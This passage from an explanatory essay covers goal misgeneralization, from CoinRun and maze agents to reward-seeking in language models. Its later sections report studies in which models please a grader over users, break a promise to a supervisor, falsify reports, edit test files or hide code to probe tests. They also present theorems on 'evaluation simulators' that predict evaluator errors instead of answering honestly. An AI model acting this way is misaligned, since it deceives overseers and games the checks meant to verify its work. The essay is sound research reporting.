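Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, made up of $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value, to the choices of all 298 agents at once. The fitted numbers agree with the case of the red cross and the red diamond. If learning starts from zero, they imply that shape receives about two thirds of the value learned from a red cross, and colour receives slightly more than half of the value learned from a red diamond.

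The model predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71 percent of the clear cases. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.03 percent. Brown and Young also compared it with simpler versions, using a loss that is zero for perfect predictions:

| Version of the model | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
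|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No feature affects another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent would give a loss of 0.092, so the full model achieved nearly four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. It did almost as well on training histories that Brown and Young left out of the fit. The right-hand column is a harder test, because the model had to predict the effect of a second stage after being fitted without any examples of one.

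However, the version that ignores order does nearly as well as the full model. The version with only the last stage shows that an agent's earlier goals matter, but their order explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

They also trained only one agent for each history, so they couldn't measure the seed's effect directly. The model's accuracy limits how large that effect could be, because the model receives no information about the seed and couldn't have predicted so many choices if chance had mostly determined them. Seeds may still account for some of its errors.

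The fitted numbers are unlikely to hold for other agents, since Langosco and colleagues' agent, which had a broadly similar network, seemed to favour colour. The model explains how salient features turn into preferences, but someone has to train agents in the same setting first to find out which features are salient.

### Why salience can settle a tie

It takes little to make a feature salient. Extra copies of the dish's position made Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents more likely to pursue the dish. Apart from those copies and the reward, the dish and the cheese were interchangeable.

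When two objects always appear together in training, the number of inputs representing each one can determine how much a learner values it. Suppose a learner estimates reward as a weighted sum of its inputs, starts with every weight at zero and adjusts the weights step by step. It always sees the cheese and the dish together, with a reward of 10. With one input for each object, both weights grow at the same rate and stop at 5. With one input for the cheese and six for the dish, all seven weights grow at the same rate and stop at $10/7$, so the cheese is worth about 1.4 and the dish about 8.6. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, and the second has no more information about the dish than the first.

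One learner divides the credit equally and the other assigns most of it to the dish, even though the tie between the two goals and the set of solutions that fit are the same in both cases. Only the way the weights change during training explains this difference.

### The argument from simplicity

Many researchers expect that training generally favours whichever goal is simplest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal, because such proxies are easier to learn.

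*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, argues that training should favor simpler goals because they require fewer of the network's weights to have particular values. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A search that starts at random should be more likely to end up on the surface. The post applies this argument to CoinRun, where "go to the end" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

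Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) make the idea precise in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They study an idealized Bayesian learner with a probability distribution over policies, and measure a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. This is roughly how quickly the volume of nearly perfect parameter settings shrinks as the allowed regret decreases.

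In the example with three weights, suppose regret grows with the square of the distance from a solution. Settings with regret below $\epsilon$ then lie within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of a solution. Their volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ around the surface and to $\epsilon$ around the line, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for the simple goal and 1 for the complicated one. After $n$ episodes, the learner has ruled out settings with regret much above $1/n$. The remaining volume around the surface is larger than that around the line by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 after 10,000 episodes.

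More training in the same levels makes this learner more likely to have the simpler goal, because each goal is a region of perfect and imperfect settings, and data eliminate the imperfect settings faster around the complicated goal. This is consistent with the earlier result that the odds between "the coin pays" and "the end pays" never move when both predict the same rewards, since that result concerned two exact hypotheses. A real network that behaved like this learner would produce the same failure with almost every seed, even though both goals earned equal reward.

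When the goals aren't tied, the learner trades simplicity against regret. For large $n$, Elliott and colleagues show that a simpler policy can have more probability than a better one if

$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G,$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\delta G$ the difference in regret. With $\delta\lambda = 200$ and $\delta G = 0.01$, the better policy overtakes after about 250,000 episodes. With $\delta G = 0.001$, it takes about 3 million. On this account, an agent can pursue a proxy for a long time when levels that penalize it are rare, and then switch.

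Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in real training, using a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40 percent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but took a route through the cheese if such a route existed. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed level within each stage and dropped between them. Over 25 agents, the average estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across the three stages.

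The agents learned simple policies before complicated ones, and an experimenter who stopped training in the middle stage would have found an agent with a misgeneralized goal. During the final stage, $\lambda$ gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that, at equal regret, training kept moving towards simpler ways of encoding the same behaviour.

These results support simplicity as an influence on training, but they don't show that it determined whether the agent pursued the coin or the end of the level. Elliott and colleagues measured stages that differed in regret, and didn't compare two goals with equal regret. The results also leave open how closely ordinary training, which follows one path through the space of weights, resembles a learner that weighs all settings at once.

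### Where simplicity runs out

Other experiments fit the rule less well. A yellow line is just as easy to describe by its red component as by its green one, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why one agent used red and another green. It's also hard to see why a cross should be simpler than a ring. We could say that the cross is simpler for this network, but without an independent measure of simplicity, the claim only restates the result. The local learning coefficient could provide one if someone estimated it for rival goals before testing which one agents learn.

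The forum post also cites Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent, which learned the simpler behaviour first. But chopping faster always earned more reward at that stage, so reward alone is enough to explain the order.

A commenter on the post suggested looking at the order in which a network learns things instead of the final size of each solution. That explanation would fit CoinRun. An agent that moves at random will find that moving right leads to reward long before it can recognize a coin. Once it reaches the end of nearly every level, little reward is left to gain, and the pressure to develop a coin detector disappears, just as learning stops in Brown and Young's model when the goal's value is high enough. The first stage in Elliott and colleagues' maze, moving up or left regardless of the cheese, is a similar habit. Nobody has traced the CoinRun agent's training closely enough to confirm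 this account.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another version of this, in which a trait that the reward function ignores becomes more common if it correlates with reward, but only if the agent already displays it sometimes.

Brown and Young's results seem to favour an explanation based on the order of learning, since a preference for simple solutions to the current task wouldn't preserve a goal from an earlier one. But a learner that pooled its experience from both stages, ignoring their order, would also keep both goals, and the version of their model that ignores order is almost as accurate as the full one. The clearest evidence that order matters comes from the smaller set of cases in which two goals shared a feature and reversing their order changed the result.

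### Frequent feedback

The other advantage Langosco and colleagues attribute to proxies is denser reward, which fits the game of keys and chests best. The agent had to collect a key before every chest it opened, so "collect keys" would have given more frequent feedback than "open chests". This difference could have affected training through the critic. If the critic predicts more future reward when the agent picks up a key, training reinforces the pickup before the agent opens a chest.

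CoinRun fits too, because an agent can move right at almost every step but reaches a coin only once. But in both games the denser goal is arguably also the simpler one, and Langosco and colleagues didn't vary density separately from simplicity. Density can't explain the choice between colour and shape, because an agent that reaches a red cross reaches both at once.

No single rule accounts for all the experiments. Even within one CoinRun network, the actor and the critic learned different proxies, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases.

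### From possible to probable

Identifiability theory can show that two goals are tied without considering the learner, so its results are general but can't predict which goal an agent will have. Friedl and colleagues' lemma has the same limit, because it assumes only that training *may* produce either agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reported how often each outcome occurred in one small maze, and Brown and Young showed that such outcomes can be predictable without being identifiable.

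Retraining with 2 percent of the coins moved made the agent far less likely to run past them, so whatever bias it had against seeking coins was weak enough for a small amount of evidence to overcome. In the earlier example of a Bayesian learner that allows for a 1 percent chance of a wrongly recorded reward, two moved coins would bring odds of ten thousand to one against the coin to almost even. The retraining results therefore make it hard to defend the misspecification view by arguing that the intended goal had a negligible prior probability. Even if training almost never finds a coin-seeker in the original levels, a bias that little evidence can overcome could still produce that result when both goals fit the rewards equally well.

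## Whether the same reading fits language models

The coin agent started with random weights, and moving a few coins in training was enough to change what it pursued. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on language models, but these models can already write about almost anything when it begins, including how developers train them. Their goals are also harder to observe, because an answer can look right whatever goal the model is pursuing.

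### Two early examples

In 2022, Shah and colleagues found an example of goal misgeneralization that involved no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Every sample expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was $6 + 2$, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

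At least three rules fit the samples: ask for each unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask for each unknown but always ask at least one question. Gopher followed the third. A single sample with no unknowns would have distinguished it from the first, which was the intended rule. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent unnecessary questions.

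InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's judgments of its answers, is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues describe its intended goal as being helpful, truthful and harmless, and the goal it pursued as being informative even when that was harmful. Training may not have distinguished between these goals if it included few harmful requests. But the reward itself was wrong if people gave high marks to harmful but informative answers. The model's answers could look the same in both cases, so classifying the failure requires knowing what was in the training data.

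### A grader in place of the coin

Language models now get many of their rewards from a grader, an automated process that scores their output, for instance by running tests on code. A model can score well by doing what the user wants, or by working out what the grader checks and supplying that. If the grader always rewards what users want, both approaches earn the same reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They compare such a model to the coin agent, with the grader's approval as the proxy. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from an intermediate version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. A user asked for a random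 odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model considered the grader in its written reasoning and answered 4.

Language model training differs from CoinRun in that the grader can make mistakes. CoinRun's reward function rewarded what its designers wanted in every possible level. When a grader makes a mistake, it rewards what it approves of instead of what the designers wanted, so training on those cases would penalize the intended goal.

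### Two theorems on honest answers

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. In their setting, developers train an AI system to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers they can't check. An honest answer is the one most probable under the system's own model of the world. An evaluator (a person or a program) rewards answers that match its own best guess. A system can therefore earn rewards by predicting the evaluator's guess instead of reporting its own. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does this an evaluation simulator.

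According to one theorem, if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and always misses one kind of bug, which appears in 20 of them. A system that recognizes the bug and reports it honestly matches 980 labels, while an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's labels, matches all 1,000. Only the simulator is robustly capable, because a robustly capable agent earns the best possible reward.

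Real training does not have to reach the best possible score. The honest system scores 2 percent below the best, so training that stops within 2 percent of the best could still produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied the same reasoning to games, where imperfect training allowed an unwanted proxy goal to survive.

The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly, but code written to conceal its bugs would fool them later. Honest answers and predictions of the engineer's labels earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method doesn't favor any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the simulator, which predicts the labels, instead of an agent that answers honestly. The theorem follows from Lemma 1, which covers goals that training doesn't distinguish.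 Neither gives the probability of the bad outcome.

The problem is underspecification if the evaluator is always right in training, and reward misspecification if it makes mistakes there that the model can learn. But the remedy that worked in CoinRun can turn underspecification into reward misspecification. If developers add the deceptive code to the training set and the same engineer labels it, the wrong labels will favour the simulator.

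| Training situation | Do the two goals earn the same reward? | Effect of adding cases that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end | Yes | Favours the coin |
| Evaluator correct in training but not elsewhere | Yes | Favours the simulator, if the same evaluator scores them |
| Evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training | No, the simulator earns more | Favours the simulator further, if the same evaluator scores them |

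So the developers need a better evaluator as well as more varied questions. They could also use evidence other than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues, whose impossibility result applies to training that depends only on behaviour, suggest that examining a network's internal workings might provide the missing feedback.

Neither theorem tests the view that goal misgeneralization comes from model misspecification. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes a system that has no concept matching the question. The simulator in their proofs may represent the correct answer.

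### Breaking the tie with opposed beliefs

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out what the coin agent was pursuing. For an equivalent test on a language model, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the grader had certain preferences. They could have stated in the prompt that the grader and the user wanted different things, but a capable model might disbelieve this or recognize it as a test.

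Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would not have shown whether the model was trying to please the grader. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, to explicit loops. If it then uses more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, the researchers found that models did make such inferences.

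They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader $G$ preferred a feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as users, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If neither authority affects the model's choices, the gap is zero. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means that it follows the other authority. The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better.

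Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints saved at different stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

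The largest effect came from a test of honesty in which the model could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

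The difference in behavior between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that happened to lead the model to believe this would have made the late checkpoint look safer. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

These results bear on whether a missing hypothesis could explain the failure. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and broke its promise. The model acted on what it expected the grader to reward even though it could represent what its developers wanted.

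Still, explanations that involve beliefs about reward suit a language model better than the coin agent. The coin agent never produced a hypothesis about its reward, whereas these models behaved differently when Højmark and colleagues changed what they believed about the grader. A model with such beliefs could also fail because they are wrong, for example by misjudging whether a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues note that this happens but expect further training to reduce such errors, and they don't count them as a problem specific to reward-seeking.

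### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test correctly identified all three on short programming problems. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, but it still makes the size of a single gap less reliable than a change between two versions of a model.

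They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks that could be passed by editing the test files. For list comprehensions on the short problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than test editing.

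The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was less clear on some tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

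The o3 trend also doesn't show that the two goals earned equal reward in training. The grader may sometimes have rewarded work that users would not have wanted, in which case reward-seeking earned more. That would be reward misspecification, and the test can't distinguish it from underspecification because it measures what the model learned, not why training favoured it.

### When variety favours the proxy

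*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* analyses how traits spread with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In the simplest case, where an answer either has a trait or lacks it, selection changes the trait's frequency $p$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}),$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. A trait that correlates with reward can therefore spread even if the reward function ignores it.

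Reasoning about the grader could spread in this way even if the grader always rewarded what users wanted. A model would score no better by reasoning about the grader than by reasoning about the user's wishes, but it would score better than if it did neither.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

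This might happen because varied training gives a general strategy more chances to be reinforced than any task-specific habit. If a model practises one kind of task 10,000 times, training can reinforce a habit specific to that task 10,000 times. If the same practice is spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific habit can be reinforced only 100 times, while a strategy of working out what the grader will reward can still be reinforced 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line when initial probability and task variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

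Højmark and colleagues argue that a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking in a language model, because a strategy of satisfying the grader earns reward wherever there is a grader, including where the grader is wrong. This is compatible with the results from Monster Gridworld and CoinRun, where more variety in training restored the intended goal. Variety favours whatever continues to earn reward when the situation changes, and in CoinRun that was seeking the coin.

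But the intended goal, doing what the user wants, works across as many tasks as pleasing the grader does, provided the grader is accurate. The count above therefore explains why variety might favour either goal over a collection of narrow habits, but it gives no reason to expect the model to learn to please the grader rather than pursue the intended goal. Which goal it learns would depend on the grader's mistakes and the model's inductive bias. The o3 study doesn't test the prediction, since it varied the amount of training but not the range of tasks.

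### Earlier training and faulty rewards

Much of a language model's inductive bias comes from its earlier training. A CoinRun network has to learn to detect coins from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned about users, promises and graders from text. This could make the intended goal easier to learn, but it does the same for reward-seeking. When Højmark and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b favour users, early versions often went back to placing OpenAI's policies above users' requests, which shows how strong such a bias can be. The original model also favoured the grader before anyone trained it to exploit tests, though OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on it, so text may not be the only cause.

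Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from earlier goals after training on new ones, and developers also train language models on many objectives. But Brown and Young trained their agents in two separate stages, which is simpler than how language models are trained. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes modern post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text, as mixing different reward functions with supervised examples. This could produce a conditional policy, which behaves differently in environments that the model can tell apart. For example, a model might serve users in conversation but pursue the grader's approval in coding tasks, so no single goal would describe it.

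Later safety training may not undo reward-seeking. If training penalizes a reward-seeking model for lying in a particular test, the model may learn only that graders punish lying in tests like that one. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

The most important difference from the coin experiment is that the rewards are faulty. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. Exploits also appear outside toy settings. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

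When exploiting a flaw earns more reward than doing the task properly, training favours the exploit, and underspecification is no longer the main explanation. Developers can counter this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that follows instructions can then exploit the flaw and earn as much reward as one that aims only to satisfy the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this technique as a reason to doubt that reward-seeking and similar motivations are inevitable. The technique can remove the advantage that faulty rewards give to reward-seeking, but training still doesn't determine whether the model becomes motivated to follow instructions or to satisfy the grader.
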